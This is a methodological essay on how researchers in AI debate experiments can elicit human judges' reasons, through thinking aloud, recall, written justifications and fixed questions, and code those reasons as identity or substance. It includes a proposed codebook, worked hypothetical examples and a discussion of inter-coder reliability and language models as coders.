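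Reading a debate takes longer than answering a trick question, and judges may find thinking aloud more intrusive. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 people how thinking aloud had affected them during half an hour of searching the web and taking notes about gut bacteria and health. Their answers described 21 effects, some contradictory. Five people said it helped them focus, and three said it broke their concentration. The study had no silent group for comparison, so these are participants' own theories about the effects.

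One person said that thinking aloud "made me choose a path" and stick to it. A debate judge who announces after two turns that she prefers B may feel similarly committed. Three people felt self-conscious, including one who took the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid. A self-conscious judge might reach the same verdict without mentioning her union. The recording would then understate how often judges thought about group identity, even if thinking aloud changed no verdicts.

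Online recording makes the method cheaper, but participants may drop out. MeasuringU, a firm that studies how people use websites and software, found in its own data that thinking aloud roughly doubles the dropout rate and makes tasks take about 20 percent longer. If the judges who drop out are those who dislike explaining themselves, the remaining recordings will not represent the whole group.

### Recalling thoughts afterwards

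Ruth could instead read and decide in silence, then receive this request:

> Please tell me everything you can remember thinking while you read the debate, starting with the first turn.

Ericsson and Simon expect people to recall their thoughts best immediately after a short task, when some of those thoughts are still in short-term memory. But six turns of argument take several minutes to read. Ericsson and Simon also estimate that storing a new item in long-term memory takes eight to ten seconds of attention, so a passing reaction to half a sentence may leave nothing for Ruth to recall.

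Russo and colleagues also had their students recall their thoughts after solving a problem. When the students could see only their answer, they reported fewer thoughts than students who were thinking aloud, from 25 percent fewer for addition to 74 percent fewer for the visual patterns. When they could see the original addition problem, they reported about a third more than students who were thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that these students were partly solving the problem again and reporting the new steps as memories. Students who were thinking aloud may also have left out some steps, since talking competed with the addition for their attention.

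Debate researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to show Ruth the transcript again. She would remember more with it in front of her, but she could also find reasons in it that had never occurred to her. Without it, she might remember little beyond her verdict and the last thing she read.

In other research on decisions, *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who thought aloud said more, and revealed more about the steps between first seeing the options and choosing. People who reported afterwards said more about the final choice. Those additional statements may appeal to researchers who want to explain a verdict, but they may not be memories, because someone who already knows what she chose can work out why a person might have chosen it.

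*Methods For Arguer Reconstruction Of Arguments* (1998) compared the two approaches in a small experiment where pairs of students discussed whether to legalize marijuana for medical use. Some typed their messages and spoke their thoughts about each one they received. Others talked, then watched a video of the conversation and paused it to comment. Students who commented during the argument did so on 79 percent of the other person's turns, compared with 57 percent for those who watched the video. The comments on the video more often supplied a reason for the other person's view or stated a disagreement with it. The timing may not explain these differences, because the analysis covered only five people in each condition and one group typed while the other talked. The typed version does show a practical advantage of written debates, since a judge can speak her thoughts while reading the arguments.

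### Explaining the verdict in writing

A written justification is a free-text explanation that the judge gives after her verdict. It is the cheapest method, since there is nothing to transcribe, and most people write only a sentence or two. Dewitt, Liefgreen and colleagues (2025), in *‘Please explain your response’*, a guide for researchers who run online surveys, recommend putting a text box on the page after the main question and reminding people what they answered. Ruth would see:

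> You chose debater B. Please explain your response.

Ruth writes, "Rural families would lose money." A coder learns from this which consideration she thought worth giving, but not the order of her thoughts, what she considered and dropped, or whether she had preferred A for the first three turns.

The wording of the question affects which kind of reason Ruth gives. Byrd and colleagues point out that people asked to explain an answer can take this as a request to justify it rather than to recall what they were thinking. To elicit a memory, researchers could ask her, "What was going through your mind when you chose B?" That might prompt her to mention the union, which she may regard as part of what happened but not as an argument. They could also provide two boxes, one for the best reasons to choose B and one for what led her to choose it. This would at least encourage judges to separate a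 justification from a theory of what caused the verdict.

A judge who decides many debates should be asked about a single debate. Ericsson and Simon warn that people can answer a general question, such as how they did a series of tasks, from their beliefs about how they ought to do them. If Ruth were asked how she usually judges debates, she would probably say that she weighs the evidence.

#### Before or after the verdict

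Dewitt and colleagues recommend collecting the explanation after the answer because writing may change people's thinking more than speaking does. They cite unpublished data from one of their studies of a probability problem. Of the 99 people who simply answered, 5.1 percent were correct, compared with 16.7 percent of the 60 who received brief training in thinking aloud and had to write out their reasoning before answering. Because the second group had both the training and the writing task, either could have produced the improvement.

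Giving reasons first does not always lead to a better decision. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) asked students to rate several strawberry jams. Students who analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who did not. In a second experiment, students who analyzed their reasons for preferring certain college courses made choices that matched expert opinion less. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose.

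A judge who had to write before deciding might therefore favor whichever side was easier to defend in a sentence, which could reduce the influence of group identity. Lawyers describe something similar when they say "it won't write" of a ruling that seems sound in a judge's head but looks unbalanced when she tries to write it down. If Ruth had to write first, she might notice that her only answer to A's point about equal payments was that her union opposed the tax, and choose A. Her verdict would no longer depend on the union, but it would be a poor guide to how she judges debates when nobody asks for reasons.

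Asking afterwards avoids this problem only if the judge does not expect the question. The students in the experiment by Russo and colleagues knew that they would have to recall their thoughts, and this sometimes changed their accuracy even though they solved the problems in silence. However, Dewitt and colleagues note that people who do not expect to write an explanation may put little effort into it or leave the study. They take no firm position on whether to warn participants. Researchers can also surprise a judge only once, because after her first debate she will expect to explain the next verdict.

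#### Optional or required

Judges could skip the explanation in the detective-story experiment, whereas the COVID-19 experiment set a minimum length for comments. Dewitt and colleagues advise against minimum word counts and compulsory waiting times, which in their experience annoy people and lead them to write irrelevant text. They prefer to remind anyone who leaves the box blank, pay slightly more than the task requires, and tell participants so at the start. They report no experiment comparing these approaches.

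Spain strictly requires criminal juries to give reasons for their verdicts. According to *Reasoned Verdicts* (Burd and Hans, 2018), jurors answer a list of questions about the facts, then write down which evidence they relied on and why. A judge reviews the answers, and a court can overturn a verdict if the reasons are inadequate. Even so, one jury's stated reason for an acquittal was "witnesses". Burd and Hans found no research directly comparing juries that give reasons with juries that don't, but they suspect, based on psychological research on decisions, that the requirement does little to improve verdicts.

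People whose reasons will be reviewed also have a motive to write whatever will pass. The same could happen in AI debate if researchers paid judges for explanations that cited evidence, or discarded verdicts with poor explanations. Judges would soon stop writing reasons like "My union is against it", whether or not those reasons still influenced them.

Dewitt and colleagues say an answer is informative only if the person has insight into what she was thinking, makes the effort to recall it, and chooses to report it honestly. Any of the three could have been missing when Ruth didn't mention the union. Dewitt and colleagues think researchers worry too much about invented explanations in online surveys, where people are anonymous and readily admit to guessing. They recommend more skepticism when people feel they have to defend themselves, as doctors might when explaining a decision that turned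 out badly. Judges who take sides on a political question may be more like these doctors than like ordinary survey respondents.

### Asking fixed questions

In structured elicitation, researchers ask every judge the same questions, so they can compare the answers without first sorting free text. The table shows four forms it could take in Ruth's debate. She would answer the first three questions after her verdict and the last one before it.

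| Question | What Ruth might answer |
|---|---|
| "How convincing was each of these points, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very)?" | Equal payments 3, rural driving costs 6, drought damage 2, the union's opposition 3 |
| "Divide 100 points among them to show how much each affected your verdict." | 15, 80, 5 and 0, in the same order |
| "What, if anything, would have changed your verdict?" | "If A had given a figure and farm families broke even." |
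| "Before you choose, write at least one reason for choosing A and one for choosing B." | For A, "Everyone gets the same money back." For B, "We drive further than anyone." |

#### Ratings and points

Ratings ensure that every judge considers the union. If Ruth leaves it out of a written explanation, a coder cannot tell whether she rejected it as a reason or never thought of it, but if she gives it no points, she is claiming that it had no effect. The drawback is that researchers have suggested the idea to her. Ericsson and Simon regard a problem solver's unprompted mention of an intermediate goal as stronger evidence that she had that goal than a yes to a question that names it, because she could say yes without remembering anything. The same doubt applies to the detective-story experiment, where many judges who were asked about bias reported it even in plain debates.

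Researchers who use a fixed list also assume that the judge thought in their categories. If she did not, she has to work out an answer on the spot, and Ericsson and Simon point out that researchers can't tell this from the answer. An "other" line helps, but many judges will leave it blank. A judge who has just chosen B may also rate B's points more highly because of that choice.

Asking judges for the ratings before the verdict could change the verdict. Wilson and Schooler's experiment with college courses included another group that evaluated every feature of every course, and whose choices also matched expert opinion less closely. The researchers suggest that considering many features makes the options seem more alike. Setting criteria before the debate, which psychologists have proposed as a remedy for bias, would change the judge's task even more.

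Dividing points among reasons forces the judge to make trade-offs that ratings let her avoid, but a reason given few points can still decide the verdict. Suppose a judge assigns 47 points to the equal payments, which favor A, and 45 to driving costs and 8 to the union's opposition, which both favor B. If the points measured the reasons' real weights, and those weights simply added up, B would win by 53 to 47. Without the union's opposition, A would win by 47 to 45. The reason with the fewest points would therefore have decided the verdict, and a coder who recorded only the main reason would miss it. This assumes that people know their own weights, which is doubtful.

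#### Asking what would have changed the verdict

Asking a judge what she would have done if the debate had been different comes closest to the definition of influence. But she cannot answer from memory, because she never judged that version. Ericsson and Simon call this probing for hypothetical states, and they mention an earlier study that asked people how they would have reacted to a story without certain passages.

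Researchers can ask an open question, as in the table, or name the factor: "Would you still have chosen B if nobody had mentioned your union?" An open question reveals what the judge thinks was missing, but she may not consider removing something that was there. Naming the union makes her consider it but also shows her what the researchers suspect, and most people would probably rather say they would have chosen B anyway. Either answer is a prediction that researchers can test on other judges. For instance, they could add a figure for farm families to A's argument in half the debates and see whether more judges chose A.

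#### Reasons for and against

Asking a judge for reasons on both sides records what she saw in the position she rejected, which a justification usually leaves out. Ruth's reason for choosing A shows that she understood the plan to return the revenue. Her two reasons do not show which one persuaded her, however. Lawyers and psychologists have also been interested in asking for both sides mainly as a way to improve decisions.

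Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, studied 239 professional and 372 lay judges at Swedish municipal courts. All of them read about an assault trial in which one witness had recently served a prison sentence for weapons offenses. The researchers asked about half, chosen at random, to write down why the conviction should count against the witness's credibility and why it should not. All the judges then rated how far it did. Reasons for counting it included that he had no inhibition about breaking the law, and reasons against included that he was testifying under oath.

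| Judges | Conviction not relevant | Somewhat relevant | Clearly or strongly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, no reasons (143) | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| Professional, reasons for and against (96) | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Lay, no reasons (201) | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Lay, reasons for and against (171) | 61% | 30% | 8% |

Writing reasons made little difference to how much weight judges gave the conviction. Seven professional judges who did not write reasons called the conviction clearly or strongly relevant, and none who wrote them did. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87 percent probability that writing reasons had reduced the weight professional judges gave it. They describe this as weak evidence. For lay judges, the probability was 38 percent. They were much more confident that lay judges gave the conviction more weight than professionals did.

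Most of the judges ignored the conviction, so there was little bias to remove. The groups may also have differed from the start, because fewer professional judges returned the version that asked for reasons, and the researchers excluded anyone who received it and wrote none. The remaining 96 may have been unusually patient or less busy than their colleagues. There was also no agreed right answer, since a prior conviction could reasonably affect how far a court trusts a witness.

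The result is some evidence that asking debate judges to write reasons on both sides need not change their verdicts much. It provides little evidence about judges with a strong loyalty, because the Swedish judges had no apparent stake in whether anyone believed Tony T.

### Checking whether the questions changed the verdict

Russo and colleagues conclude that theory cannot yet predict when reporting one's thoughts is harmless, and they recommend including a silent group in every study. In a debate experiment, researchers could randomly assign some judges to give only a verdict and compare their choices with those of judges who also give reasons. A difference between the groups matters when researchers use explained verdicts to learn about judges who decide in silence, but it may not matter if an AI system will always be trained on verdicts from judges who explain themselves.

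To test whether asking for reasons changes the effect of group identity, researchers would need to vary both the request for reasons and the remark about the union. Suppose they have four groups of 100 judges. Among the silent judges, 60 choose B with the remark and 45 without it, an effect of 15 percentage points. Among those who think aloud, 52 choose B with the remark and 45 without it, an effect of 7 points. The effect is about half as large among judges who think aloud, but the 95 percent margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 19 points either way, too wide to tell whether thinking aloud reduced the remark's influence. Reducing the margin to 8 points would take roughly 2,400 judges in total.

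Researchers don't need a silent group if they ask an unexpected question after a single debate, because the question comes too late to affect the judge's verdict. They can combine methods by asking for an open explanation first and putting the fixed questions on a later page. If the fixed questions came first, Ruth would see the union on a list before she wrote anything, and researchers couldn't tell whether she would have mentioned it unprompted.

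## How are reasons sorted into identity and substance?

Someone has to interpret open-ended explanations before researchers can count them. When Ruth writes "Rural families would lose money," one coder might classify it as a prediction about the tax and another as loyalty to people like her. A codebook sets rules for such cases in advance, so that coders working independently would classify her sentence the same way. Psychologists and political scientists have built coding schemes that cover parts of the problem.

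### Thoughts about the message and thoughts about its source

In thought-listing, researchers show people a persuasive message and ask them to write down what they thought about it. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty did much to develop the technique in persuasion research, and Cacioppo and colleagues later reviewed it for clinical psychologists in *Mapping Cognitive Structures and Processes Through Verbal Content* (1997). Coders usually sort the thoughts by whether they are favorable.

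Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, also separated thoughts about the message from thoughts about the person delivering it. In her first experiment, she analyzed responses from 183 students who read an interview with a university administrator. He first either praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave two or six arguments, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and the rest expected a different topic. After giving their own opinion, the students had three minutes to list their thoughts. Two raters sorted these into six categories, which Chaiken illustrates as follows.

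| | About the message | About the communicator |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "The economic advantages of the trimester agree with me" | "He was very polite" |
| Negative | "Reason for trimester not sound logically" | "He was a little close-minded" |
| Neutral | "He said REM (sleep) can be controlled" | "Hesitant about talking about self" |

Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after reading six arguments from an administrator than after reading two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Likability mattered for the other students, whose opinions moved 2.6 points on a 15-point scale towards the likable administrator's position and 1.2 points towards the unlikable one's. But the contrast between the two groups of students was statistically weak.

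The experiment varied the administrator's likability, so the listed thoughts can be compared with a known influence. Among students who expected a discussion, those who listed more positive thoughts about the message had changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.41). Thoughts about the administrator had little relation to opinion change in either group, although an analysis that included other measures found a hint of a link. A coder who selected the students who wrote most about the administrator would therefore not reliably have found the ones he had influenced.

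Chaiken's two headings also differ from identity and substance. "He was very polite" is about the communicator but not about any group he belongs to, so a codebook for debate has to separate a speaker's group from the speaker's behavior.

### Voters' reasons in Swiss referendums

Colombo (2016), in *Partisan, not Ignorant*, coded the reasons Swiss citizens gave for their votes on 34 national proposals between 2008 and 2012. After each voting day, interviewers telephoned a sample of citizens, asked for their main reasons for accepting or rejecting a proposal, followed up with "And what else?", and recorded up to six answers.

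To measure voters' competence, Colombo scored the reasons they gave. She gave 0 points for no answer, 1 for a cue unrelated to the proposal's content, and 2 for an argument about the content. She added a point if the voter supported at least one argument with a reason, and another if the voter gave two distinct arguments.

| Score | What the voter gave | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No answer, or "I don't know" | 21.9% |
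| 1 | Only a cue, such as "I listened to my party" | 8.9% |
| 2 | One argument without support, such as "I think this is fair" | 15.4% |
| 3 | One supported argument, or several unsupported ones | 46.7% |
| 4 | Several arguments, at least one of them supported | 7.1% |

About 70 percent could therefore give a reason that concerned the policy. More than 8.9 percent may have mentioned their party, because Colombo counted only each voter's best answer. If someone cited both the party and the cost of a proposal, she scored the answer as an argument and did not record the party. She also gave "I followed my gut feeling" the same score as following a party's recommendation. Both choices are fine for measuring competence, but a study of group identity has to record every mention of the party and keep it separate from hunches.

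The results also show that the difficulty of a question affects what people write. The share of voters with no answer was nearly twice as high for the more complex proposals as for the less complex ones. If judges gave fewer reasons in a debate about pension rates than in one about animal welfare, researchers could not attribute the difference to group loyalty.

Colombo (2019), in *Principled or Pragmatic?*, divided voters' arguments differently, into appeals to principle and appeals to consequences. Voters used the two about equally often, and appeals to principle were not confined to particular issues. Right-wing voters argued from consequences more often than others did. A codebook that treated principles as a sign of group identity would therefore flag right-wing voters less often than others.

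### Building the codebook

Suppose 600 judges have each explained a verdict on the carbon tax in a sentence or two. Researchers must first choose the unit, the piece of text that receives a code. Chaiken's unit was the single thought. Her raters reported only how many thoughts of each type a student had listed, so they could have agreed on a number while counting different thoughts. Dewitt and colleagues code the whole answer, because answers to open-ended survey questions are usually so short that dividing them gains little.

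The whole answer is also a suitable unit for coding debate verdicts. To calculate a mention rate, researchers need to know only whether each judge referred to a factor. Coding whole answers avoids disputes about where one reason ends. "My union is against it because rural families would lose money" might be one reason or two, but a coder treating it as a whole answer gives it one code for the union and one for the cost. However, a passing remark counts as much as three sentences of argument. Researchers who care about the number or order of reasons would have to split the answers first.

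The codes for identity and substance must be able to overlap, because a judge can easily care about both her union and the price of fuel. Dewitt and colleagues point out that whether codes can overlap depends on the subject matter. In their example, a study of whether people infer guilt from someone's detention, nobody could sensibly say both that detention made guilt more likely and that it gave no information.

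#### Drafting the categories

Some categories should come from theory, namely the definitions of identity and substantive considerations. Others should come from a first batch of answers, since judges will give reasons that no theory predicted. Liu and colleagues drew their codebook from the explanations, which made sense for detective stories. But a small batch can easily miss a rare reason. If one judge in 20 mentions her group, the first dozen answers have a 54 percent chance of containing no such mention. With 60 answers the chance falls to 5 percent, so our researchers might set aside 60 at random to draft the codebook.

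Dewitt and colleagues usually end up with five to ten codes and prefer to stay near five. They have used as many as 20, but found so many hard to explain to readers. They always include an unclassified category for nonsense, unusual views and anything a coder cannot confidently place. A coder who is still undecided after about ten seconds should use it.

Their caution reduces guesswork, but it can leave many answers uncounted. In the detention study, 40 percent of the 363 answers were unclassified. Caution might also lower the count of identity considerations in particular, because people often refer to their side vaguely. Researchers can check for this by rereading the unclassified answers and reporting how many might refer to a group.

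#### Writing the rules, piloting and freezing

Each code needs a definition, a rule for when to apply it, a rule for when not to, and one or two clear examples. The rule for when not to apply a code is easy to neglect, but without it coders would count judges as giving an identity reason when they mention their union but dismiss it as a reason.

Two people then independently code a new batch of perhaps 60 answers. For each disagreement, they write down a rule that would have settled it. If this leads to major changes in the codebook, they test the new version on another batch. Once the codebook is final, they code the remaining 480 answers. Dewitt and colleagues exclude from the final counts any answers that coders discussed during training. Dewitt and colleagues also estimate half an hour of coding per hundred answers, so the main coding would take each person about two and a half hours,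 or longer if using nine codes slows them down.

Dewitt and colleagues usually work more loosely. The first coder changes the categories while coding the data, then recodes everything under the final version. That is reasonable for exploring what people think, but a researcher who sees the running totals before the rules are final can adjust a rule until identity looks as common, or as rare, as she expected. Freezing the codebook before the main coding prevents this. If researchers later find a serious flaw, they can still correct the rule, as long as they recode every answer and report the change.

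### A proposed set of codes

The codes below are an untested proposal for policy debates. The first three mark identity considerations, the next four mark substantive ones, and the last two belong to neither group.

| Code | Apply it when the judge relies on | Do not apply it when |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | What a group she belongs to thinks, wants or does | She mentions her membership only as background, or to say it did not matter |
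| Debater's or source's group | Who a debater or source is, works for or sides with | She objects to a source's methods or past errors (Evidence) |
| Group interest | A gain or loss for "us" or "them" | She predicts who would gain or lose without identifying with or against them (Consequences) |
| Stated value | A principle that she puts into words | She gives only a label, such as "our party's values" (Own group) |
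| Evidence | A fact, figure, example or expert opinion, or the lack of one | The expert's affiliation is her reason (Debater's or source's group) |
| Logic | Whether an argument holds together or answers the other side | She says only that a debater was evasive (Debater's conduct) |
| Consequences | What the policy would do | She cares about the effect because it falls on her own side (add Group interest) |
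| Debater's conduct | Tone, confidence, politeness or evasiveness | She names the argument that went unanswered (Logic) |
| No stated basis | A hunch, or nothing beyond the verdict itself | Any other code applies |

The second code covers judges who treat an AI debater as if it had a party or profession, for instance by writing that B "talks like an oil company." Conduct has its own code because a judge who chooses the calmer debater is not responding to a group or to the merits of the tax. The code "no stated basis" is separate from the unclassified pile, which holds answers nobody can interpret, because a judge who says she guessed has given a clear answer.

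Coders apply every code that fits, and a judge counts towards the identity total if she receives at least one of the first three codes. Coders also tick a separate box whenever an answer mentions a group membership, whatever role it plays.

### Coding eight answers

These invented answers are about the debate that Ruth judged, in which A argues for a carbon tax and B argues against it.

| | Judge's answer | Code |
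|---|---|---|
| 1 | "My union is against it, so I went with B." | Own group |
| 2 | "B stayed calm and A kept dodging." | Debater's conduct |
| 3 | "This will hurt farmers." | Consequences |
| 4 | "As a parent, I worry about the droughts my children will live through." | Consequences |
| 5 | "The experts I trust are for it." | Evidence |
| 6 | "I didn't believe the bit about rural families. That is what their side always says." | Debater's or source's group |
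| 7 | "A farmer should decide what happens on his own land." | Stated value |
| 8 | "It's a tax on the countryside. Farm families would pay more than they got back." | Consequences |

The first two are easy to code. If the second judge had written "A never said what a farm family would pay," the code would be Evidence, because she would have pointed out a missing figure.

**"This will hurt farmers."** This reason receives the code Consequences, as Ruth's answer about rural families does, because the judge predicts an effect that anyone could weigh. "This will hurt us farmers" would also receive Group interest. Naming a group that gains or loses is not enough for Group interest, because every tax falls on somebody and the code would then apply to most of the arguments in this debate. Researchers could still defend that broader rule, since it would detect loyalty in judges who avoid the word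 "us." The narrower rule also has odd results. One of Colombo's examples of a well-supported argument is "Immigration has to be restricted because otherwise our traditions get lost." The word "our" would add Group interest to Consequences, although a voter who wrote "Swiss traditions" might have meant the same thing.

When a judge uses a phrase such as "as a parent", coders cross it out and see whether a reason remains. Worry about the droughts that children will live through is a reason for anyone, with or without children, so that answer is coded only as Consequences. "As a parent, I stand with other parents on this" gives no reason once the membership is removed, so it is coded as Own group. This rule suits a study of what judges offer as reasons. A study of how often judges bring up their groups can instead count every such phrase, because the judge chose to mention her membership while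 explaining a verdict. If 24 of the 480 judges rely on a group and another 48 mention one only as background, the share is 5 percent under the first rule and 15 percent under the second. Researchers can report both shares if coders record background mentions in the separate box.

A judge who cites "experts I trust" may trust them because of their training or because they share her politics, and she doesn't say which. Under the proposed rule, coders mark this answer as Evidence unless she ties the experts to a group, as in "our own economists," because members of any group could weigh expert opinion and the other debater could answer it by questioning the experts' record. A more cautious coder could leave the answer unclassified. Either rule is defensible, but researchers should choose one before the main coding and report how many answers depend on it.

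A judge who explains her verdict with "That is what their side always says" is rejecting a claim because of who makes it. "Always" must refer to people outside the debate, since an AI debater in a single debate has no history of saying anything, though she might only mean that she was tired of a familiar argument. If she had added that the figures never support the claim, her reason would also be coded as Evidence.

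The answer about a farmer's land is coded as Stated value even if nearly everyone who writes it votes for the same party. If the rule depended on who usually holds a value, coders would need to know each party's views, and the codes would have to change whenever those views did.

**A reason that repeats a slogan.** Suppose "a tax on the countryside" is the slogan of a party that opposes the tax. The judge may have picked it up from the party or from debater B. Colombo found that in Switzerland, a campaign's framing of an issue affected whether voters justified their choice by principle or by consequences, so judges could plausibly borrow their wording too. The answer is coded as Consequences because it goes on to claim that farm families would lose money, which somebody could check.

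If the slogan stood alone, coders could reasonably choose No stated basis, because it makes hardly any claim, or Own group, because repeating it could be a way to declare loyalty. No stated basis is easier to apply consistently, because coders will recognize some parties' slogans more readily than others'.

### What coders should not see

A coder who knows that the judge belongs to a party that supports the tax will probably read "That is what their side always says" as partisan. If the judge belongs to no party, the same coder may read it as a complaint about a stale argument. Over hundreds of answers, the coder, rather than the judges, would create a link between party membership and identity considerations.

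Knowing the verdict causes a similar problem. If a coder sees that a union member chose B, she may suspect that his point about fuel costs hides loyalty to the union. She might accept the same point as sincere from a member who chose A despite the costs. If researchers then compared verdicts with codes, they would partly be measuring the coder's suspicions.

Dewitt and colleagues therefore recommend that coders see neither the experimental condition nor the participant's other responses. They put the answers in random order and hide the other spreadsheet columns. In a debate study, coders should not know the judge's verdict, party, profession or earlier opinion, or whether her transcript contained a planted remark. For strong claims about the counts, Dewitt and colleagues also want a second coder who does not know what result the researchers hope for.

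Coders can often infer hidden information from the judges' reasons. Researchers can replace "I went with B" with "I went with one side," but anyone who reads "Rural families would lose money" can guess the verdict. Similarly, a judge who cites the union's opposition probably read a transcript that included the remark about it. In such cases, Dewitt and colleagues advise researchers to say that the coding was only partly blind and to make weaker claims about differences between conditions. Researchers could also measure the problem directly by giving two sets of coders the same answers with different party labels. If the labels change the codes, the coding rules leave too much to the coders' interpretation.

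### When a judge gets no identity code

Ruth's answer is coded as Consequences, which is correct for what she wrote, even though the remark about the union decided her verdict. Better coding rules would not help, because she did not mention the union in her answer.

Dewitt and colleagues compare an open answer to a conversation in which the participant gets only one turn, so she leaves out whatever seems obvious or unimportant. They conclude that mentioning a thought can be strong evidence that she had it, but omitting it is generally poor evidence that she didn't. Even a mention shows only that she had the thought, not that it determined her choice. Tom, for example, cited his union but would have chosen B anyway.

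Identity can also affect which substantive reasons a judge accepts. Colombo and the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi followed Swiss voters through two referendum campaigns and found that the voters tended to favor arguments that fitted their party attachments and discount the rest. Such a voter can argue sincerely and in detail about costs without mentioning her party, even though her party is part of why the argument convinced her. A coder would record her reason as Consequences, just as for someone who had worked through the figures with no party in mind.

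Asking people to recognize thoughts instead of listing them may recover some of what they leave out. *Counting Every Thought* (Huang and Hutchinson, 2008), a study of reactions to advertising, found that thought-recognition and belief-verification tests can outperform thought-listing when people are unwilling or unable to report certain thoughts. Debate researchers could show judges a set of thoughts after the verdict, including "My union is against this," and ask which ones they recognized. The researchers would need to show the same set to judges whose transcripts never mentioned the union, to find out how many people claim a thought merely because it is on the list.

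## How reliable is the coding, and can a language model do it?

Two people can apply the same codebook to the same answer and still disagree, so the count of identity considerations can depend partly on who did the coding. Researchers estimate how much by having two coders work through the same answers independently and checking how often they agree. Identity considerations are usually rare, so the simplest measure of agreement can be very high even if the coding is useless.

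### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of explanations to which both coders gave the same code. Suppose two coders each read 480 explanations of verdicts on the carbon tax, and each codes 24 as relying on a group (an identity consideration). If the two sets don't overlap, the coders disagree about 48 explanations and agree about the other 432. That is 90 percent agreement, even though they did not agree on a single identity consideration.

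The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that allows for the agreement two coders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned codes at random at her own overall rates. Multiplying the two coders' rates for each code and adding the products gives $p_e$. Both coders in the example used the identity code for 5 percent of answers and not for the other 95 percent, so $p_e$ is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905. Kappa is then about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If the coders' two lists of 24 answers had shared 18, agreement would have risen only to 97.5 percent, but kappa would have been 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

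Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from how common each code is overall. Alpha can handle more than two coders, gaps in the coding, and ordered scales. With two coders and simple categories, it usually comes out close to kappa. Content analysts commonly ask for at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values down to about 0.67.

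Percent agreement and alpha also diverge in real coding. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, each coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Few texts concerned commercial issues, and the coders agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a text did, but alpha was only 0.37. They agreed 88 percent of the time on whether a text concerned fiscal policy, and alpha was 0.73.

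Alpha can be low for a rare code even when the coders were careful. Nakamura and colleagues point out that with 100 texts, changing one label can change alpha a lot. Researchers should therefore also report how many answers each coder gave the identity code and how many answers both coders gave it. These counts (for example, 24, 24 and 18) are easier to interpret than either coefficient.

### Agreement in the detective-story experiment

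For judges' written explanations about detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues report percent agreement from before the coders met to settle their differences. The kappas in this table are this report's approximations, calculated using the published counts from after the meeting instead of each coder's own counts.

| What the coders recorded | Agreement before the meeting | Agreement expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
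|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | 80% | 24% | 0.74 |
| Task the judge seemed to think she was doing | 70% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Whether she expressed uncertainty | 81% | 71% | 0.34 |
| Whether she alluded to a bias or flaw | 80% | 75% | 0.21 |

The coders agreed equally often about main reasons and about allusions to bias, but their agreement about bias is much less impressive because more of it could have come from chance. There were eight main reasons to choose from, and even the most common accounted for well under half of the explanations. In the published counts for allusions to bias, 206 of the 240 explanations were coded as having none, so two coders assigning codes at random in those proportions would have agreed three quarters of the time.

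The value of 0.21 is rough, and the real kappa could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.5, depending on how often each coder used the codes for a bias or a flaw before the meeting. Even 0.5 would be low for codes that determine the mention rate. The coders disagreed about some 48 explanations, but only 34 ended up with either code, so at least a dozen disputed explanations must have ended up with neither. More generous coders might have counted those as allusions.

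### What a consensus meeting repairs

A meeting lets the coders correct slips. One coder may have missed the words "my union" at the end of a long answer or typed a code in the wrong row, and she will usually admit the mistake once the other points it out. The meeting also gives every answer a single code, which researchers need for counting.

Once two coders have talked until they agree, their agreement doesn't show whether another pair would choose the same codes. The more senior coder may have prevailed, or the two may have reached an understanding that they never wrote down. Liu and colleagues settled only some of their disagreements in two categories, and discussion raised agreement from 70 to 84 percent for the judge's task and from 81 to 88 percent for uncertainty. The figures from before the discussion are the evidence about reliability, and Liu and colleagues were right to publish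 them.

Nakamura and colleagues avoided such meetings because they wanted to know what the written instructions could achieve alone. Written instructions can be passed on to another team, unlike an understanding between two colleagues. On one task, about references to an adversary's domestic politics, alpha among the three coders was about 0.27. They then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When they coded the same texts again, alpha rose to about 0.64. Familiarity with the texts may have helped, but several language models, which had no memory of the first round, also came closer to the human codes.

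People can code short, simple answers very consistently. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used 5,072 German answers about why people took part in a survey panel. Two survey researchers had sorted them into 22 categories, agreeing with a kappa of 0.91. Most answers contained only one reason because the survey provided a separate line for each. A judge's comment such as "my union is against it and A never gave a figure" is harder to code because it combines two reasons.

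### Language models as coders

Two people can code 480 answers in about an afternoon, but 50,000 would take them weeks. A language model could code them all using the same codebook. How well it would do depends on the model and the task, and findings from two years ago are already a poor guide.

Von der Heyde and colleagues used GPT-4o and two smaller open models to code the German survey answers. The models' performance differed greatly, and only GPT-4o with further training on human-coded answers was satisfactory. Without that training, the models coded some categories better than others, which distorted how common each reason appeared to be, and this is what a mention rate measures.

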